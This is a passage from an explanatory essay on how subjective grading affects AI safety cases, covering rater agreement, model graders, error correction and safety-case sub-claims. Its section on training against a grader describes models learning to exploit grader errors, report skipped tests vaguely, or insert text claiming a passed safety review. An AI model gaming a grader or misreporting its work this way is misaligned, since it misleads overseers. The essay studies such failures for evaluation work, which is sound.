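Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing marks. On an ordered scale, it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. Alpha for A and B is again about 0.32. Both statistics fall below zero when graders disagree more than they would by chance.

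*BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents that analyse biological images. An expert and a model grader agreed on 97 per cent of the most critical items, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert marked just eight of these 221 items as failed, and the model grader agreed on four of those eight.

Kappa can be low even when the graders are good, because it also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If two graders each catch 90 per cent of harmful outputs, wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa will be about 0.82 when 15 per cent of outputs are harmful, but about 0.42 when 1 per cent are. Under the protocol in *EnterpriseVal* (2026), which is for business uses of AI, a score can affect a decision only if kappa is at least 0.6; otherwise, the evaluator must revise the rubric. This rule is sensible for common faults, but for rare ones it could lead a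 developer to rewrite a good rubric.

For a safety case, the full table is more useful than any single statistic. The failure rate for the transcripts that A and B graded is 0.5 per cent if both graders must flag a failure, 1.5 per cent if the developer uses either grader alone, and 2.5 per cent if one flag is enough. A developer whose limit is 1 per cent could pass or fail depending on which rule it uses, so it should choose the rule before seeing the results.

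The table also allows a rough estimate of how many failures both graders missed. If every flag is right and the graders miss failures independently, B's catching five of the 15 failures that A found suggests that B catches about a third of all failures. B's 15 flags would then be a third of the total, so there would be 45 failures, 20 of which both graders missed. The estimate would be lower if some flags were false alarms, and higher if both graders tend to overlook the same subtle failures.

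### How far safety raters agree

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 exchanges with AI models. They agreed on 92.6 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.66. One flagged 161 exchanges as harmful and the other 103. Together, these figures imply that both flagged 93, the first alone flagged 68 and the second alone flagged ten. They differed mostly in how bad an answer had to be before they called it harmful. The harm rate is 15.3 per cent by the first person's standard and 9.8 per cent by the second's. Harmful answers were far more common in this sample than in the full collection, where the rate was between 1.5 and 3.1 per cent, so kappa would probably be lower there.

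A test's result can depend heavily on the rule for settling disputes between raters. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harm to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 for labels of "harmful" or "safe". The raters disagreed about 143 of 525 exchanges and called 17.5 per cent of the rest harmful. An additional rater then decided the disputed cases, which brought the overall rate to 23.6 per cent. Counting every disputed exchange as safe would have given a rate of about 13 per cent, and counting every one as harmful would have given 40 per cent.

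Judgements about whether an agent exceeded its authority also vary widely. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses a set of 100 agent transcripts that five people checked for actions outside the permitted scope. All five saw a violation in 57 transcripts, at least three did in 74, and at least one did in 89.

The choice of items can also change how reliable grading appears. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) chose prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified, and kappa was 0.55. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped eight samples because the situation was ambiguous or several labels were defensible. Dropping such samples makes a benchmark tidier, but a deployed model will still encounter ambiguous situations, and a safety case has to cover them.

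Agreement between raters can also depend on which model they are grading. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated harm on a five-point scale. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.82 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.69 for answers from Mistral's Pixtral 12B, where they often disagreed about the most harmful answers. A developer therefore has to measure agreement on its own model's outputs rather than rely on a figure from another study.

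Experts do not necessarily agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions, after a 90-minute session of practice and discussion. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the replies, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but only by about 0.14 points.

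The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the replies made the chatbot's limits clear, a scale on which alpha was −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be giving therapy.

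Jafari and colleagues see this as a clash of clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot resolve. The clash is real, but the rubric could have specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary. The psychiatrists would then probably have given more similar marks, while still disagreeing about whether the rubric was right. Some other findings are less secure. With only three raters, it is hard to tell whether a difference reflects a school of thought or one person's habits. The paper also describes 5 as the best mark on every scale, but elsewhere interprets high marks on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best mark on those scales too, the psychiatrist presented as most worried about harm was the least worried.

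Disagreement between graders can also be larger than the difference an evaluator wants to detect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tests whether giving AI agents written instructions for specialist tasks improves their work. Experts rated the work 0.39 points higher on average with the instructions, but two experts marking the same piece differed by an average of 0.67 points. A developer who claims that a new safeguard made answers slightly safer could easily face the same problem.

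### Agreeing about the wrong thing

Graders' scores can be reliable without being valid. If every grader mistakes a polite tone for harmlessness, they may all give a good score to courteous instructions for making a poison. Harvey and colleagues found in interviews with ten researchers that people often pursued high agreement because reviewers expected to see it, even when they doubted that it was the best sign of quality.

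In *BIABench*, an expert used a rubric to mark how professionally AI agents had carried out and reported their analyses. Five runs whose final results scored below 0.1 out of 1 still received between 0.74 and 0.82 for their process. The expert had reason to give these marks, since nearly every agent had worked professionally, but they were not evidence that the analyses were correct.

The psychiatrists' marks for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, even though the two are different (a meteor strike is severe but unlikely). The psychiatrists may have formed one overall impression of danger and recorded it twice. If so, multiplying the two marks to measure risk would count that impression twice.

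Automatic scoring can also be consistent without being accurate. One of Anthropic's biology tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. A program scores the designs, so the scores are easy to reproduce. But Anthropic warns that the program may reject some approaches that could work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. An expert's judgement might be less consistent but more accurate.

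A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between test tasks and the ability they stand for can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected policy, and it offers a checklist for benchmark designers. Harvey and colleagues likewise recommend checks beyond agreement, including content validity, which means that the rubric covers the whole concept. For instance, if a rubric counts only step-by-step instructions as harmful, graders cannot use it to record that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions.

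The best way to check human judgements is to compare them with what later happens. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts first judged AI-written protocols to be accurate in late 2024, and that the protocols have since proved feasible. This is good evidence that the experts' judgements reflected the protocols' real quality, but showing that novices could follow them would take a laboratory trial with novices. Judgements about deception are much harder to check this way, because later events may never reveal what a model was trying to do.

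### Borrowing from hazard analysis and expert elicitation

Engineers who analyse hazards must also rely on opinion, but they define their severity ratings by consequences. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, a hazard is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The analyst rates likelihood separately, then uses a table to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

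AI developers can copy this in part. For example, the phrase "moderate safety issues" in the 0-to-5 scale could become "an adult without training could use this answer to injure one person". But someone grading a chatbot's answer must guess who will read it and what else they know, whereas an engineer often knows what happens when a brake fails. Better wording alone will not be enough, because the psychiatrists had detailed descriptions for every mark and still disagreed.

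Other fields have developed methods for collecting estimates from groups of experts. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer separately, see anonymous feedback on the group's answers and then revise their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a later version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The group then discusses the main disagreements, and each expert makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

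*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses the same method. Cybersecurity experts look at the hardest task a hypothetical model can solve, then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to reach consensus. This would suit AI grading well because it separates disputes about what a rubric means from disputes about what is harmful.

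Collecting risk estimates from experts is slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Each expert must give 50 such sets of answers for one model of ransomware attacks, and the whole study takes weeks or months. By comparison, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

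Nuclear safety and other high-stakes fields have also long used structured expert judgement, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) points out. One approach, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who have proved reliable. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the true values. An expert who does this for 20 questions should miss about two. An expert who misses ten is overconfident, so their judgement gets little weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

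A developer could estimate how many failures a grader misses by hiding 50 transcripts that contain known failures among the real ones. If the grader catches 40, the estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, and the developer can use that to correct its count of failures. With only 50 planted transcripts, the estimate would be rough, and the grader's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 90 per cent. The planted failures would also have to be as subtle as the real ones.

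Panels for the most serious risks are often too small for such methods to work well. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it criticises the company for relying so heavily on what may be fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to publish the number of graders, their qualifications and how they were recruited, so that readers can at least judge the panel.

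None of these methods can calibrate a grader on a question of values, because there is no known answer to compare against. Averaging makes sense for estimates of how often an attack would succeed, but the average of two incompatible moral standards may be one that nobody accepts. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) had fifteen people label 270 cases with the most a shopping agent should do without checking with the user, and kept the full spread of answers instead of choosing one. People agreed most about whether a purchase could be reversed, and least about price and whether the product was suitable. A developer that reports its results this way can say, for example, that a third of people would object to what its agent did, and whoever approves the safety case can decide whether that is too many.

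## Using AI models as graders

A panel of experts cannot read every output from a large test, so developers often use another AI model to grade them. A model grader, also called an LLM judge, receives an output with a rubric and returns a mark. It is fast and cheap, and with the right settings it gives the same output nearly the same mark every time. But the criterion is still subjective. If experts disagree about what counts as deceptive, the grader applies one interpretation, and the developer may not know which.

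### From a rubric to an estimate

The developer writes a rubric, puts it into a prompt with each output, and fixes the AI grader's version and settings so that others can repeat the test. Experts then grade a sample of the same outputs without seeing the grader's marks. If the developer rewords the prompt to bring the grader closer to the experts, it needs a fresh sample for the final comparison, because the old one will make the grader look better than it is.

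This comparison gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. The developer uses both to correct the failure rate and measures them again whenever it changes the grader or the model under test.

The procedure treats the experts' labels as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) assumes that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Even a perfect correction therefore gives only the failure rate that these experts would have reported.

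### Simple and elaborate prompts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) tested five grading methods on material that experts had already marked: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about specialist biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

The simplest method, called single rubric, puts the experts' own rubric into one prompt. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the list-of-items method checks one required item at a time. The last method uses DSPy, a program that searches for the prompt wording with the lowest error on artificial examples.

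The researchers measured the average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the scale. These are the errors with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, and those of the baseline graders:

| Method | Essays | Harmful replies | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
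| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| Baseline grader | 28.6 | 34.6 | – | 12.9 |

RAND's main result is that the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The smaller reduction is for DNA orders, compared with GPT-4.1 nano, and the larger is for harmful replies, compared with Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading. But these baseline graders also used single-rubric prompts, so the reductions reflect the advantage of a stronger model. The evidence for simplicity comes from comparing methods on the same model. The single rubric clearly did best with GPT-4.1 on harmful replies and DNA orders, while most methods did about equally well on essays and biology.

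The elaborate methods failed erratically. DSPy made GPT-4.1 much worse at grading harmful replies but left the other four graders only slightly worse than with the plain rubric. On DNA orders, four of the five graders had exactly the same error after DSPy rewrote their prompt, which suggests that it led them all to give the same marks regardless of quality. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the artificial examples. Checking one item at a time helped some weaker models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent.

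GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also did at least as well as people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Its error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Only three people graded each set, and Dev and colleagues call this a preliminary pilot. All five AI graders were inexpensive models that newer ones have since surpassed, and none was a reasoning model.

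For a safety case, the developer needs to know the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately. When failures are rare, average error can be low and percentage agreement high even if the grader misses every failure.

### A model grader in a surgical clinic

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, examine what it would take to rely on a model grader where a mistake could kill someone. They built a mock clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One AI agent plays the anaesthetist and summarises the patient's risks. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries. A model grader then scores how well the anaesthetist's summary matches each specialist's.

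The danger is an omission, such as failing to mention that a patient once took the cancer drug bleomycin. Even years later, the high oxygen levels that are routine under anaesthetic may cause such a patient fatal lung damage.

The grader gives up to 30 points for covering the specialist's risks, 30 for critical items, 20 for correctness and precision, and 10 each for the order of priorities and the recommended actions. A summary that covers nine of ten risks but misses a critical one could score 27 for coverage, 12 for critical items (the most the rules allow after a major omission) and 40 for everything else. The total of 79 falls in the "medium" band, which sounds tolerable, so the design caps the total at 69 after such an omission and sends the case to a person.

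This cap works only if the specialist agent notices the risk. If both agents overlook the bleomycin, their summaries agree and the score stays high. Clegg and colleagues also found that the grader's prompt included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies but did not specify by how much. When they asked the model how it calculated coverage, it gave a formula that was not in its prompt. They do not accept such an explanation as evidence of what the model actually does.

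Clegg and colleagues propose doing the arithmetic in ordinary code that a reviewer can trace, linking each finding to an extract from the patient's record, and justifying the weights by the harm at stake. They also propose that a person review the case when the agents agree too little. These are sensible rules for any model grader, but Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, so they do not show that a grader built this way would be accurate enough.

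### Correcting the failure rate

A developer that has measured its grader's error rates can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Researchers have long used the formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders.

Let p be the true failure rate, q the share of outputs that the grader flags, se its sensitivity and sp its specificity. The flags include real failures that the grader caught and harmless outputs that it flagged by mistake:

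q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (se + sp − 1) × p + (1 − sp)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags outputs at random. When it is 0, the formula is undefined.

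Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. In 100,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1 per cent of the outputs, which is 11 times the true failure rate. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8 per cent, are real failures. The formula recovers the right answer:

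p = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

### How specificity swamps the estimate

This works because the example supplies the exact specificity. A real developer has to estimate it, and when failures are rare, a tiny mistake ruins the result. The next table keeps the flagged share and the sensitivity as they were and changes only the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
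|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.46% |
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimated failure rate or makes it negative, an impossible value. Sensitivity matters far less here. If it were 80 per cent instead of 90, the estimate would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent.

Suppose the developer measures specificity on 1,000 outputs that experts consider harmless, and the grader flags ten of them. The estimated specificity is 99 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 98.2 and 99.5 per cent. The corrected failure rate could then be between zero and almost 0.7 per cent. If the safety case requires a rate below 0.2 per cent, this test cannot show whether the model passes.

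To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points using a model grader, experts would have to label about 190,000 harmless outputs. Without the grader, they could reach the same precision by labeling about 15,000 outputs chosen at random.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a model grader is worth using in this way. With unlimited model grading and a large, fixed number of human labels, a grader that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of output gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. For a grader that is right 99 per cent of the time, the range is about 1 to 99 per cent. The failures that matter most in a safety case often occur at rates below 1 per cent.

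They also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None beat human labelling alone, though stronger models came closer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1 mini beat it. The correction is still valuable when a developer has already used a model grader. In a simulation with a weak grader, the usual confidence intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

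### Combining human and model labels

For rare failures, a developer can use the grader as a filter and have people read everything it flags. In the example above, they would read 1,089 outputs and find the 90 real failures, so false alarms would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90 per cent gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. If the sensitivity were really 80 per cent, the correct total would be about 113, a much smaller error than those in the table.

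After filtering, the developer still has to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If people read 1,000 of the unflagged outputs and found no failures, the rest could still contain about 300. Planted failures, like those used to test human graders, give a better estimate of the grader's sensitivity if they are as subtle as real ones.

Reading only the most alarming flags may be a good way to find serious incidents, but it reveals little about how often the automated review is wrong. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's system for reviewing the past work of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and those they see are not a random sample.

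When failures are more common, prediction-powered inference makes better use of a small set of human labels. It takes the failure rate estimated from the grader's labels and adjusts it by the average gap between human and grader labels on a sample. Suppose the grader flags 12 per cent of 10,000 replies as harmful. People label a random sample of 500 replies and find that 8 per cent are harmful, while the grader flagged 11 per cent of the same sample. The grader was 3 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 9 per cent.

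A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged share in full set − flagged share in sample)

The estimate is again 9 per cent when λ is 1, and 8 per cent, the human figure alone, when λ is 0. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor grader gets little weight and has little effect on the estimate.

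Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample that resembles the full set of outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the sample than in the full set, as they would be if the developer had added some to measure the grader's sensitivity. The Rogan–Gladen formula can be used with such a sample, provided that the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

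### When either model changes

A grader needs a new comparison with the experts whenever the grader or the tested model changes. The need is easier to overlook when only the tested model changes, but the new model's mistakes may be less obvious, and the same grader may miss them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to exam questions. On mathematics, Google's Gemma 4 graded both models about equally well, with a J of 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.67 for those from Qwen 2.5. On biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. A developer that measured the grader on one model and reused the result for the other would have badly miscorrected the scores. In one comparison, such reuse led to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, about which model was better.

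Reusing old error rates does more damage as J shrinks, because the correction formula divides by J. In one of Fiedler's simulations, reuse made the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. He recommends that evaluators report J for each model, with its uncertainty, before they rely on any correction. Reporting J for each model removes part of the saving from reuse.

Researchers do not always have the labels to measure a grader's error rates on the material it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make the same point. In a sample built around AI-written reviews, the model recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. The study then assumes that the same rates hold for pairs of human reviews, which it acknowledges is plausible but untested. Even for the AI-written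 reviews, 94 pairs are so few that the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 per cent.

### Biases in model graders

Averaging grades over thousands of outputs removes random mistakes but not biases. Dev and colleagues list three biases that researchers have found in model graders: their grades depend on the order and length of the replies, and on whether the grader's own model wrote them.

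A grader choosing the better of two replies may favour one because of its position, for instance by preferring the first. The developer can run each comparison twice, swapping the replies, and count a verdict only if the same reply wins both times. Marking each reply separately, as RAND did, avoids the problem.

A grader with a length bias gives longer replies higher marks than their content deserves. In a test of harm, length may lead the grader to judge a long reply full of warnings as responsible even though it contains a working recipe. It may also lead the grader to pass a single sentence as harmless even though it gives an attacker the one missing fact. Evaluators can check for this bias by padding or shortening some replies without changing their meaning and seeing whether the marks change.

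A grader may also favour text by its own model or a close relative, perhaps because the style is familiar. This matters a great deal when a company uses one of its models to grade another. Comparing the grader's marks with expert labels on text from several model families can reveal this bias, but a gap between families can have other causes. Gemma 4 was much worse at grading biology answers from its relative Gemma 3 than those from Qwen. Mistral Large, from a different company, showed almost the same gap, so the cause was probably something about the answers rather than family bias.

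Errors that the grader shares with the model under test are the hardest to find, because the two models agree. If both have learned that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, one will recommend the dose and the other will approve it. Adding graders may not help. Three graders that each miss 10 per cent of harmful outputs will all miss only one in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same outputs.

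Shared errors may have affected RAND's artificial examples, which GPT-4.1 wrote and another OpenAI model graded. The researchers kept only the examples on which the two models agreed, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden subtle biases. Human experts working from source material are the best check on shared errors because they are less likely to have learned the same mistakes as the models.

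### Training a model against its grader

Developers also use model graders during training to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The model being trained learns to get high marks from the grader. This improves its behaviour where the grader is right, but where the grader is wrong, the model may learn to exploit the mistake.

Suppose a model produces 500 harmful replies in 10,000, and the grader catches 450 of them. Training then removes those 450 and leaves the other 50, so the true failure rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But the grader catches none of the remaining failures, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90 per cent to zero. If the developer uses the old sensitivity to correct the new score, it will estimate a failure rate of about zero.

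The result could be worse if training pushes the model towards harmful replies that the grader does not recognise. For example, a model penalised for admitting that it skipped a test might learn to describe its work more vaguely, which would improve its score while making it more deceptive. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. A model might also learn to include phrases that directly influence the grader's score, such as a claim that the reply has already passed a safety review.

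A developer should keep the grader used in training separate from the one that supplies evidence for the safety case. A second grader from the same family may make the same mistakes as the first, so experts also need to label new outputs from the trained model. If the developer keeps retraining until the second grader's score is acceptable, it has in effect trained the model against that grader too.

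### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models, as rated by Claude models. The index is relevant to safety cases because one of the company's capability thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic used Claude to rate the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and organised them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation. The grader used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works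 without human involvement).

By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means working at level AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

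The risk is greatest at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI does "large portions" of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does "most" of it under supervision. Two people who worked on the same project could disagree about which applies. If the grader recognised 95 per cent of the work that Claude led, but also gave that rating to 18 per cent of the rest, it would report that Claude led 26 per cent of the work when the true share was about 10 per cent.

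The February figure makes such a large error less likely, because if the same grader gave the higher rating to less than 1 per cent of that month's work, it can't have done so wrongly for more than that. But by August much more of the work may have been close to the boundary between ratings, where mistakes are easier to make. The index is therefore good evidence of a sharp rise but weaker evidence that the share is 26 per cent.

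METR has since studied the pace of research at Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This speedup fits with growing automation, but it doesn't measure the share of work that Claude leads, and Anthropic redacted much of the report.

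Anthropic could test the index by having people rate a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing both sets of ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators, who would be well placed to do this.

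## Arguing for safety from subjectively graded results

Even after a developer corrects for grading errors, its count of harmful replies depends on what the graders consider harmful. Developers use a safety case to make a claim about harm itself, but most published tests don't show how the count relates to that harm.

### Five sub-claims

Suppose graders marked four of 1,000 replies as harmful, and the developer wants to conclude that the model rarely gives harmful help. Like any test, this one must meet certain conditions, such as using attempts that resemble real use. The developer also needs five sub-claims to support the conclusion, and each has an obvious defeater.

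| Sub-claim | Defeater | What could refute the defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric captures the harm | It counts something else, such as any reply that isn't a refusal | Specialists search for harmful replies that the rubric would pass, and harmless ones it would fail |
| The developer fixed the criterion before seeing the results | The developer chose the wording, cut-off or voting rule that gave the best score | A dated record of all three, lodged with an outsider |
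| The graders are competent and independent | They cannot tell whether a reply would work, or they gain from a low count | Proof of relevant expertise, blind grading and outside employment |
| The developer has measured the graders' error | The graders miss subtle failures | Planted failures and a second, expert reading of a sample |
| The conclusion survives other reasonable gradings | Another defensible criterion puts the model over the limit | The same calculation under each criterion |

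A developer needs the last sub-claim because nobody can prove that a rubric built on a word like "harmful" captures the harm. The developer has to show instead that its conclusion doesn't depend on one contestable reading of that word.

### What tests count as harm

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the grading model.

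The researchers then gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies, which two older Meta models had produced under an automated jailbreak attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator. One reply answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

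Some evaluators mainly check whether the model did what the user asked, and others whether the result could hurt anyone. The guideline from Wan and colleagues combined these tests according to the severity of the request. If the request was about hacking or weapons, a reply with steps counted as harmful even if the steps would not work. A fake news reply had to be plausible enough to do damage.

Whether a useless set of attack instructions counts as a failure depends on the claim the safety case makes. If the claim is that a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, the instructions count as a failure because the safeguard let them through. If the claim is that the model gives attackers no real help, they may not count. The developer therefore has to choose a rubric that fits the claim, and a rubric borrowed from a well-known benchmark may not fit.

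Graders can also disagree because one of them has made a plain mistake. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 replies from one model that the human annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. No reasonable standard treats a refusal as harmful help, so a developer does not have to show that its conclusion holds under that grading.

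An annotator's competence also varies with the subject. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can judge whether a piece of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The paper's first author produced all of their human labels, which they treat as a reference point rather than the truth.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

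A developer can improve a model's safety score by rewording the grading prompt, without changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt that all used the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. It marked between 13.3 and 37.5 per cent of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from surface wording. For example, prompts that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced higher rates than those that called it an "expert in AI safety assessment".

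The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the cut-off. Wan and colleagues found that 4.6 per cent of attacks succeeded when they counted marks of 3 or more on a five-point scale, but 1.3 per cent did when they counted only marks of 5 from the same grader on the same replies.

A developer that tried all 12 of Zhang's prompts and published the lowest figure could describe its method truthfully and still mislead the reader. Fixing the prompt in advance prevents this, though it gives no reason to think the chosen prompt is accurate. Zhang had no human labels to compare the results with, and concluded only that such benchmarks are under-specified.

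The effect was much smaller for the harms that most concern frontier developers. The choice of prompt moved the harmful rate by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright, but by 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Even so, a four-point swing is far too large for a safety case with a limit of 1 per cent.

### Four failures or eleven

The choice of criterion can decide the outcome. In a hypothetical test, a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and three security experts independently judge every reply. Four replies are judged harmful by a majority of the experts and another seven by only one expert, so the count of harmful replies is four if a majority is required and 11 if one vote is enough.

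With k failures in n attempts instead of none, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution of:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

| Reading | Harmful replies | Upper bound | Meets a 2% limit? | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of experts | 4 | About 0.9% | Yes | Yes |
| At least one expert | 11 | About 1.8% | Yes | No |

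If the safety case sets the limit at 2 per cent, a reviewer can side with the most cautious expert on every reply and still accept the claim, so the experts' disagreement does not affect the conclusion. With a limit of 1 per cent, the same data support the claim only if the majority is right, so the case depends on the choice of criterion.

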